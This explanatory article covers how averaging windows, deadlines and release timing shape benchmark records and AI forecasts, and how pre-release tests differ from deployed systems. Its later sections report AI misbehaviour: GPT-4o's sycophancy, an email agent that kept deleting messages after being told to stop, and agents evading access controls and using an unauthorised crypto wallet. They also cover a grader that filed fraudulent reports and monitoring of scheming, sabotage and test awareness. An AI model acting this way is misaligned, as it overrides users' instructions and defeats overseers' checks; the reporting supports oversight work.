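The effect of averaging follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose somebody raises a price or score by u for a time d, and all of that time falls within an averaging window of length W. The push adds u × d to the total over the window. Dividing by W gives the change in the average:

u × d / W.

A ten-second push of 6 basis points moves a 60-second average by 6 × 10/60 = 1 basis point. Under a snapshot rule, the same push would move the settlement price by the full 6 basis points if it was in place at the check time. To move the average that far, the trader would have to sustain the push for the whole minute or push the price by 36 basis points for ten seconds.

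The formula applies only if the effect disappears when the push ends. If the effect lasts longer, *d* has to include that extra time. A push with a permanent effect that begins *a* seconds into the window moves the average by *u* × (*W* − *a*) / *W*. With a 60-second window, the average moves by a sixth of *u* if the push begins ten seconds before the end, half of *u* if it begins halfway through, and all of *u* if it begins before the window opens.

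Pushes to Bitcoin's price seem to fall somewhere between temporary and permanent. If three-quarters of a push remained after the first ten seconds, a push at the start of the minute would still move the average by about 79% of u, so averaging alone would offer little protection. But an early push leaves other traders 50 seconds to sell at the raised price and gives Bitcoin time to move for other reasons, so the manipulator would be much less sure of the result.

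### Closing at a random moment

A random closing time also makes it harder to prepare for one reading, just as a random reporting date would make it harder for a bank to tidy its accounts in advance. Dai and colleagues mention a random closing time as an option, along with limits on position size and a tax on Bitcoin trades near the close, but test none of them.

If the closing moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window, a temporary push of length d is active then with probability d / W. The expected effect on the reading is u × d / W, the same as for an average. But the effect on who wins can be very different. In the table, a trader pushes the price up by 6 basis points for the last ten seconds of a minute when it would otherwise have stayed constant.

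| How far the price is below the winning level | Single price at the end | 60-second average | Random moment in the minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 basis points | Push succeeds | Push succeeds | Succeeds 1 time in 6 |
| 3 basis points | Push succeeds | Push fails | Succeeds 1 time in 6 |
| 8 basis points | Push fails | Push fails | Push fails |

An average is better when the gap is too large for the weakened push to close. A random moment is better when the gap is tiny, because most pushes miss the reading. The random draw works only if nobody, including the people who run the market, can learn the closing moment in advance, and if everyone else can check afterwards that the draw was fair.

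### Choosing what to average

CME Group, a large US exchange operator, settles its hourly event contracts on a volume-weighted average over the last 30 or 60 seconds instead of a time-weighted one, so larger trades count for more. Duffie and Dworczak give a theoretical reason for such weights in *Robust Benchmark Design*. They treat a benchmark as an estimate of an asset's fair value, based on trades by people who may profit from distorting it. If the benchmark's operator can't detect or prevent the splitting of trades, the volume-weighted average is the best unbiased estimate among those that combine prices with fixed rules for weighting them.

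Weighting each trade by its volume keeps a manipulator from gaining influence by splitting trades. If every trade counted equally, splitting one large purchase into a hundred small ones would give the manipulator a hundred times the influence. The published version of *Robust Benchmark Design* also identifies the only linear benchmark that withstands a certain form of collusion between traders.

Opening many accounts on a voting site is similar to splitting a trade. But votes can't be weighted by money, because none is staked on them, and a dishonest vote may take only a few seconds. An averaging formula therefore can't replace safeguards such as verified accounts.

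### Votes that stay in the score

The 60-second average works only if the push is temporary. Votes on an AI leaderboard stay in the tally unless the site removes them, so they still affect the score after the manipulator stops voting. Nor can traders bring an overrated model's score back down by selling it. Only new honest votes dilute the effect, which can take a long time on a large leaderboard.

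Suppose a contract settles on a model's average score over 30 days, and somebody casts enough votes to raise the model's score by 8 points. The table compares the effect on this average with the effect on a snapshot at the end of day 30, ignoring any dilution by new votes.

| Start of the push | Snapshot, votes stay | Average, votes stay | Snapshot, votes removed after 3 days | Average, votes removed after 3 days |
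|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week before the window | 8 points | 8 points | 0 | 0 |
| Start of day 16 | 8 points | 4 points | 0 | 0.8 points |
| Start of day 28 | 8 points | 0.8 points | 8 points | 0.8 points |

If false votes stay in the score, a manipulator can defeat the average by casting them before the window opens. A random closing day has the same weakness, since the false votes already count on every possible day. New votes dilute them only a little. If honest voting increases the total by 10% at a steady rate over the 30 days, the early false votes still add about 7.6 points to the average.

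Averaging still makes a last-minute push much less effective. A manipulator who has to start earlier gives the site more time to notice and remove the votes. The push becomes temporary, and the u × d / W rule applies, only once the site removes them. The average also reduces other brief distortions, such as a calculation error that the site fixes within a day.

Counting only votes cast during the window would remove the effect of earlier pushes, but each dishonest vote within the window would count for more. If 10,000 of a model's 50,000 votes fall within the window and 100 of those are dishonest, they make up 1% of the votes counted instead of 0.2%.

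## How deadlines affect forecasts of benchmark records

An average over a window suits a score that can rise or fall. A benchmark's record score, the best result anyone has reported, can only rise unless somebody withdraws a result or changes the rules for what counts. It stays flat until someone reports a better result, then jumps. A forecast of the record on one date is therefore partly a forecast of when companies will release their models.

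### How much two weeks matter

Suppose record-setting releases arrive at random, every 120 days on average. The chance of at least one in a period of d days is

1 − e^(−d / 120).

For two weeks this is 11%, so moving the deadline by two weeks changes the answer about one time in nine.

| Shift in the deadline | Chance that the record is different |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.8% |
| 2 weeks | 11% |
| 30 days | 22% |
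| 120 days | 63% |
| 1 year | 95% |

The two-week figure hardly depends on the releases coming at random times. If they came exactly every 120 days and the deadline fell at a random point in the cycle, the chance would be 14/120, or 12%.

Over a year, the regularity of releases matters much more. Suppose each release adds 8 points to the record. If releases arrived at random, there would be about three in a year, and the record would rise by 24 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 × √(365/120), or about 14 points. Even a forecaster who knew the trend exactly would often be wrong by that much. With a release exactly every 120 days, the standard deviation would be less than 2 points. Real schedules are probably somewhere in between, since companies plan their launches but also react to one another.

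A flat record may also mean that a benchmark has little room left for improvement. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are too close to tell apart statistically and their scores are near the benchmark's apparent ceiling. The paper reports signs of saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. A later deadline would make little difference to a forecast of a new record on such a benchmark.

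### A record published on the last day

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley launched a contest to forecast the records on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the website Hypermind predicted what each record would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the record was then 6.9%. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%.

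The actual record was 50.3%, set by Google's language model Minerva. Google made Minerva by training an existing model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, so elicitation also contributed to the score.

Google's announcement, *Minerva* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022), is dated 30 June 2022, the day of the contest's deadline. SiliconANGLE (2022), a technology news site, covered it that afternoon. The researchers had submitted their paper to a preprint server at 18:54 GMT on 29 June. The table shows how the forecast would have done with slightly different deadlines.

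| Deadline (end of day) | Record if the announcement counts | Record if the submission counts |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 29 June | 6.9% | 50.3% |
| 30 June | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The forecast was 12.7%, which was 37.6 points too low because the record was 50.3%. If the record had been 6.9%, the forecast would have been 5.8 points too high, and the contest would have suggested that forecasters were too optimistic about AI and mathematics. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence.

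The earlier deadline would have hidden a real forecasting error. The forecasters had expected the MATH record to take until June 2025 to pass 50%, so Minerva was about three years ahead of their trend. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record, for a separate 2026 forecast. Minerva's score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, the June 2022 record was about 68%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Progress was slower than expected only on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

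In his review of the second year, Steinhardt found that forecasters had done better on MATH. A version of GPT-4 had raised the record to 69.6% by June 2023, within Hypermind's predicted range and at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published in July 2022. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. But the MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's range. GPT-4 had set that record in March, more than three months before the deadline, so an unlucky date cannot explain the second miss.

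### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 in which 421 people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. The table gives the benchmark results from Epoch AI's review.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting record | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research (1 = expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
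| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those for 2022. Some participants gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, so their stated uncertainty was about right.

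OpenAI announced its model o3 halfway through the survey, so later participants had information that earlier ones lacked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters from before the announcement and 275 from after it. The effect was largest on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this already exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

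The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% was therefore partly luck. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. If the survey had closed in mid-December, the forecast would have looked like another large underestimate, so the date people make a forecast can matter as much as the date someone checks it.

Other starting scores were less reliable than they appeared. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, because it was the best of five attempts and the survey allowed only one. Under that rule, the record had risen to 62% in December. On Cybench, the organisers gave participants a starting record of 35% without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If participants had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, their median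 forecast would have been 72%, and it would have missed by 10 points instead of 20.

Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%. A correction to 72.6% after the review came out doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. OSWorld's makers also keep editing its tasks, and a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so scores from different months are hard to compare.

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median was too high. A late release could explain this, but so could a ceiling. All the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, and the median forecast required a single model to solve 88%. (OpenAI gave up on the benchmark two months after the deadline.)

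Optimistic forecasts for FrontierMath were probably right about the direction of progress but too early. The crowd forecast on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was 59.8%, which was 19 points too high. By June 2026, traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that a model would score at least 80% on FrontierMath's three main tiers that year.

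### Which results count, and from when

A record changes when somebody reports a result, which can be long after a company first gets that result. One participant in the 2022 forecasting contests declined to answer a question about MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. If companies take three months to publish and their best score rises by 2 points a month, the public record is on average 6 points behind their current best score.

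The people who run the tests can also cause the delay. The RE-Bench result for 2025 came from Gemini 3 Pro, which was tested on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if somebody had tested them in time. A benchmark record on 31 December is therefore a lower limit on what models could do that day.

An unreleased model raises the opposite problem, because a company may announce a score that nobody else can check. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath result before the public could use the model. The 24% in the survey was an estimate, partly because the organisers were unsure what o3 cost to run. Epoch AI's own tests later gave o3 at most 18.7%. The starting score came from OpenAI and the final one from Epoch AI. Using Epoch AI's results for both gives a rise of 22 points during 2025, compared with 17 in the table.

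The rules about method can matter as much as the deadline. In the paper behind the 2023 MATH record, a better way of choosing among answers added about 10 points, but it relied on training data that the contest did not allow. A few weeks after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code-running tool. The contest did not allow such tools either, because the problems come from competitions that ban calculators. Depending on the rules, the MATH record in the summer of 2023 was about 70%, 80% or 84%.

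### Mistaking a wait for a standstill

When a record has not changed for a while, forecasters tend to expect it to stay the same. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions, most of which required people to submit forecasts months before the date being forecast. He found that the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

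Forecasters on one question predicted what the record on One Billion Word, a test of how well a model predicts text, would be in January 2022. The score measures error, so lower is better. Somebody beat the record a few days before forecasting closed. The crowd forecast then had a narrow peak around the new record, as if no one would improve on it in the months left before January. The median forecast was 21.46, and the final record was 20.25.

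Something similar happened with COCO, a test of recognising objects in pictures. The crowd expected almost no change, but a new paper beat the record about a month after the question closed. Prieto thought the improvement was in line with earlier ones. On a question about an index of image-classification scores, the first forecasts were nearly right, but forecasters lowered them as months passed without a new record.

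It is reasonable to lower a forecast somewhat as time passes without a new record. In the example with a release every 120 days on average and 8 points per release, the expected rise over a year is 24 points. If the record doesn't move in the first six months, the expected rise by the deadline falls to 12 points because half the time has gone. But if releases arrive at random, a long wait does not make the next one less likely, and the chance that the record stays flat for the other six months is only 22%.

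Deadlines do not explain most of the large errors in the tournament. Prieto looked for near misses among the biggest surprises, and none of them seemed to involve a paper that transformed the record just before the deadline, so Minerva's timing was unusual.

### Asking for a level or a date

A forecaster can predict what the record will be on a given date or when it will reach a given level. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked 169 people both kinds of question. They were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to what happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

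| Question | Type | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record on MATH | Level | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Record on MMLU | Level | 25% | 7.2% |
| Record on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | Level | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, achieved in July 2025 | Date | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The date question surprised both groups most. The Olympiad takes place once a year, so a system that is slightly too weak one July normally gets its next chance the following July. A forecaster who slightly misjudges a system's ability can therefore get the date wrong by a year.

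The MATH forecasts changed in response to news, as forecasts did after o3. In the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the record would be above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt says this was because they failed to take Minerva into account. They raised their forecasts in the second round.

Asking when a record will reach a threshold avoids the worst effect of a deadline. If a forecaster expects a record on 30 June and it arrives on 1 July, the date forecast is wrong by one day, whereas a forecast of the score on 30 June could be wrong by 40 points. But one large jump can give questions about different thresholds the same answer, as when Minerva took the MATH record past 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on the same day. A date question also stays unresolved until someone reaches the threshold.

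People may also answer the two types of question inconsistently. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calculates for software tasks. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given success rate. When the survey opened, the best model's horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports these median forecasts.

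| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the horizon has to double about every seven months. At that pace it would pass 8 hours around September 2027, but the experts' median date for reaching 8 hours was 2030. Medians from two questions don't have to describe one consistent view, and some experts may have expected progress to slow down. Still, the panel would have seemed much more optimistic to somebody who saw only the level forecasts than to somebody who saw only the dates.

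On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This one release almost reached the experts' forecast for the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away.

In January, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, up from about five hours at the time. In February, METR estimated it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast already seemed much too low, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December. The new estimate alone was weak evidence, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the lower end would have meant almost no progress. But the model had also solved, at least once, 14 of 19 tasks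 longer than eight hours. By June, Manifold's traders gave a 96% chance that the horizon would exceed 20 hours in 2026.

### Scoring one forecast at several dates

Checking a forecast several times makes it easier to tell a wrong trend from a late release. Suppose someone predicts that a record will rise by 5 points a quarter. The table shows two ways the prediction could be 8 points too high at the end of December.

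| End of | Forecast | Record if one release is late | Record if progress is slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 45% | 46% | 44% |
| June | 50% | 52% | 47% |
| September | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| December | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Next March | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Next June | 70% | 71% | 58% |

A question about the record's level in December gives the same forecast error whether a release was late or progress was slower. A question about when the record will reach 60% gives different errors. If the late release came on 12 January, the forecast was 12 days early, but if progress was slower, it was at least six months early. The timing errors differ because, over the full series, the error in the record's level disappears after the late release but keeps growing if progress is slower.

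Checks at different dates are not independent tests, because a record never falls and one exceptional result affects every later check. Once Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, the record was certain to be at least that high at all the remaining dates in Steinhardt's contest. The forecast also has to stay fixed for later checks to test it. When people revise their predictions after each check, as they could in that contest, the later scores measure how well they learn from new results and provide little evidence about their original trend.

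Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a forecast whose trend was clearly too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the record on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% a few weeks later, by the time the institute published the results, so an awkward deadline cannot explain the five-year error.

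The size of the jump is less certain. A reader commented on the institute's article that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the previous leaders one each. A score of 5 out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The question cannot resolve below 33% even if later models do worse on new problems, so the record will still include any luck in that result.

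Another way to separate trend from timing is to compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for *AI 2027*, the group's detailed April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. It estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure covers company revenue and computing power as well as benchmarks. It also depends on how the predictions are grouped, and averaging them individually gives 75%.

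An estimate of the pace of progress based on one record depends on the check date and the counting rule. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project put the best score at 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review, credited the same model with 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% on 29 September, and judged the prediction remarkably close. The higher scores probably reflect extra computing time, which lets a model make several attempts and choose among them. Counting the higher score for Opus 4.1 narrowed the gap to the prediction by 5.5 points, compared with 2 more points from checking in late September instead of August.

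## Tests before release and the system in use afterwards

A record score stays on a benchmark's table even if the company later changes or withdraws the model that set it. This doesn't affect a claim about the record, but a claim about what a model can do for its users, or how safe it is, also requires the system in use to match the one tested. The two can differ because the company updates the model or its instructions, the service runs the same model differently, or users get more out of it than the testers did.

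### o3 as previewed and as released

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 changed between its first ARC-AGI test and its public release. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tested a preview on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported scores of 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different version from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) has the first results for the released model, and ARC Prize later added a result for its "high" setting.

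| Version | Setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | High compute | 87.5% | – |
| Preview | Low compute | 75.7% | $200 |
| Released | High | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| Released | Medium | 53% | – |
| Released | Low | 41% | – |

A question about whether an OpenAI model would pass 75% by the end of 2024 would have resolved "Yes" with a score of 75.7%, but the model that customers got four months later scored 60.8% even at its "high" setting. With about 100 puzzles in the test, the gap of about 15 points has a standard error of around 6.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

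The cause of the drop is harder to identify. The released model used far less computing time than the preview, accepted images as well as text, and had extra tuning for chat. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not directly trained the released model on it. The cost per task fell by a factor of 400, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had become worse at building models.

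Even the released model's score was uncertain for a while. At the "high" setting, it first returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the puzzles it answered early tended to be easier. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given about 30%. The later figure was 60.8%.

On FrontierMath, too, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for the preview, but Epoch AI measured only about 10% when it first tested the released model in April 2025. Epoch AI's later results were also below OpenAI's figure. Part of the gap arose because the two organizations used different sets of problems. OpenAI may also have given the preview more computing time or better tools.

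### Updates under the same name

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Three days later OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The name "GPT-4o" therefore referred to three different systems in less than a week. Results from a test on 23 April would have applied to ChatGPT on 30 April, but not on the days in between.

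*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released after its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so running them for longer would not have helped. Users noticed the sycophancy within days of the release.

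The best-known study of how a model can change while keeping the same name is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They reported in the first version of the paper that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its code that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

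Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had confused behaviour with ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%, although neither could tell whether a number was prime. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these marks as errors without checking whether the code was correct.

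The objection to the original figures was right, but accuracy still fell from 84% to 51% when Chen and colleagues revised the test to include as many composite numbers as primes. They attributed the drop partly to the June version following instructions to reason step by step less often. This is also a change in behaviour, which a different prompt might have reversed. The formatting marks were still a real fault for anyone whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically. A criterion about a model "getting worse" therefore has to specify whether it means a loss of capability or a change in behaviour.

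Dates in model names make some updates easier to see. Arena added DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to its agent leaderboard on 14 September 2026. Five weeks later, it added a version of the same model dated 17 October.

### The same model on different servers

A model can also give worse answers when nobody has changed it. In August and early September 2025, users complained about the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in how the company ran the models.

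- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load.
- From 25 August, misconfigured servers sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- Around the same time, a software error occasionally made the system drop the most probable next word from its options.

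Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline. A rough calculation shows that this can easily happen. Suppose a request is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed if it goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average success rate falls by 0.08 points. Even at 16%, it falls by only 1.6 points, less than the standard error of a 500-question test on which the model scores 80%.

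Individual users could be much worse off than this average, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests from the same user were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The same problem affects leaderboards when a model is available from several hosts. On 4 August 2026, Arena changed the source of its scores for two versions of an image model, Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, from the hosting service fal.ai to the models' native endpoints. The names on the leaderboard stayed the same, although the scores were now for a different service.

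Testing a named model every day would catch some of these changes, but a small daily test is noisy. Suppose a tracker gives a model 50 fresh programming tasks a day and the model's true success rate is 60%. Daily scores will usually fall between 46% and 74%, even if nothing changes. Averaging over 30 days reduces the margin to about 2.5 points either way, because each day brings new data.

The long window can miss short faults, the same weakness described earlier for brief pushes. If a fault lowers the success rate by 5 points for three days, the monthly average falls by 5 × 3/30 = 0.5 points, which the tracker could not distinguish from chance. Detecting short faults requires more tasks per day rather than a longer window.

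### What users can get out of a model

Testers have limited time before a launch, and users may find better ways to use the model afterwards. In November 2026 Arena described a method for evaluating apps in which an AI agent operates the finished app and judges how well it works. Using these judgements while generating apps raised a success measure from 55.4% to 75.5%. A score taken before this method existed would have understated what the same model could produce.

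Better tools don't always have this effect. Arena tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and found that the choice of harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

The simplest form of elicitation in a safety test is to repeat the request. Arena's first safety ranking for agents, published in December 2026, measured how often 15 open-weight models helped with dangerous requests. Arena took 735 requests involving hacking, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations and gave each request to every model five times. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five attempts with 28.8% of the requests.

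| Model | Share of runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.4% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% |

MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. Testing each request only once would have fairly estimated how often the model complies when people ask once, but it would have seriously underestimated what a persistent user can get.

Tests before release can therefore err in either direction. A company that demonstrates a model using an unusually large amount of computing time may overstate the performance customers will get, as with o3. A safety test done with too little effort may understate what the released model will do for a user who keeps trying.

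### What a clean safety test rules out

Even if nothing changes after the launch, a test without a single failure leaves room for many failures in use. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each session, and sessions are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

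(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At a million sessions a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day in a million sessions |
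|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But a moderately unsafe system would usually produce a clean result too. A system that fails once in 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. At a million sessions a day, it would then fail about 100 times a day.

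Monitoring a system in use can cover more runs than any pre-release test is likely to. The newsletter AiNews reported that OpenAI's internal monitoring had used GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of runs by the company's coding agents. Each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions, affected less than 1% of the traffic, though 1% of ten million runs would still be 100,000.

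The monitor found no cases of scheming or sabotage in real use, although both occurred in artificial tests. By the rule of three, ten million runs without a case would put the upper limit on the rate at about three in ten million, if the monitor misses nothing. OpenAI does not promise that, and its *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use a similar system, warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

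### When the test differs from real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the testers recognise every failure, and that test conditions match those in use, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

Arena's safety ranking shows that repeated runs of the same request can be far from independent. If MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the same 44.2% chance of complying on every run, it would comply at least once in five runs with 94.6% of requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, because the model tended to respond the same way each time it got the same request. A clean result from five runs on each of 735 requests would limit the failure rate to 0.08% if all 3,675 runs were independent, but only to 0.4% if the runs on each request always agreed, because there would then be only 735 independent trials.

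The people or programs that mark the test can also miss failures. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases the models refused a request only after taking some action. A marker who read only the final answer would have recorded these cases as successes. If the marking catches half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no recorded failures doubles to 6/n.

Matching test conditions to those of real use is the hardest part. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, spent weeks trying out OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on a test inbox. On 23 February 2026 she let it look through her real email and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent started deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. The real inbox was much larger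 than the test one, and the agent seems to have lost her instruction to wait for approval when it condensed the material to fit its working memory. However many successful tests she ran on the small inbox, she would have learned little about this risk.

The same article cites a 19.2% failure rate from a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents acted outside the authority users had given them. OpenAI's monitoring found a rate below 1% for each common type of misbehaviour. These figures cover different agents, tasks and definitions, so neither can be used in place of the other.

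Companies try to close the gap between tests and deployment by simulating real use, but Anthropic acknowledges that these simulations are never perfect. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined this ability and models' tendency to sabotage safety research.

### Incidents that came to light months later

Longer observation finds problems that a launch test missed, but discovery can come long after the event. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models had acted against instructions or without authorisation. It included six reports from the previous six months. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 reports.

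Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June. The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October. OpenAI learned of three of the four newest cases only in August or September, although all four happened in June. Anyone who judged the company's record by the incidents known on 30 June would therefore have missed most of those that had already happened.

Two of these cases show how an automated test can fail to catch misconduct.

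- An internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after finding a way around its access controls. Its written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical. The AI model that graded its work did not consistently mark such behaviour as wrong.
- On 26 June a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and used the money to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

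In the October case, the misbehaving model was a grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Forlini quotes Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who argues that undetected cheating is worse than a missed entry in a table. If the grader rewards cheating during training, the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

A count of published incidents is a poor measure of how often a company's models misbehave. The number of runs behind OpenAI's 19 cases is unknown, so we cannot calculate a rate from them. The company also chooses what to publish. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, outside researchers said the company's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled earlier ones. Fortune (2026) described further traces that independent researchers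 had found, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's wiki and over 100 messages in which agents coordinated on a statistics task.

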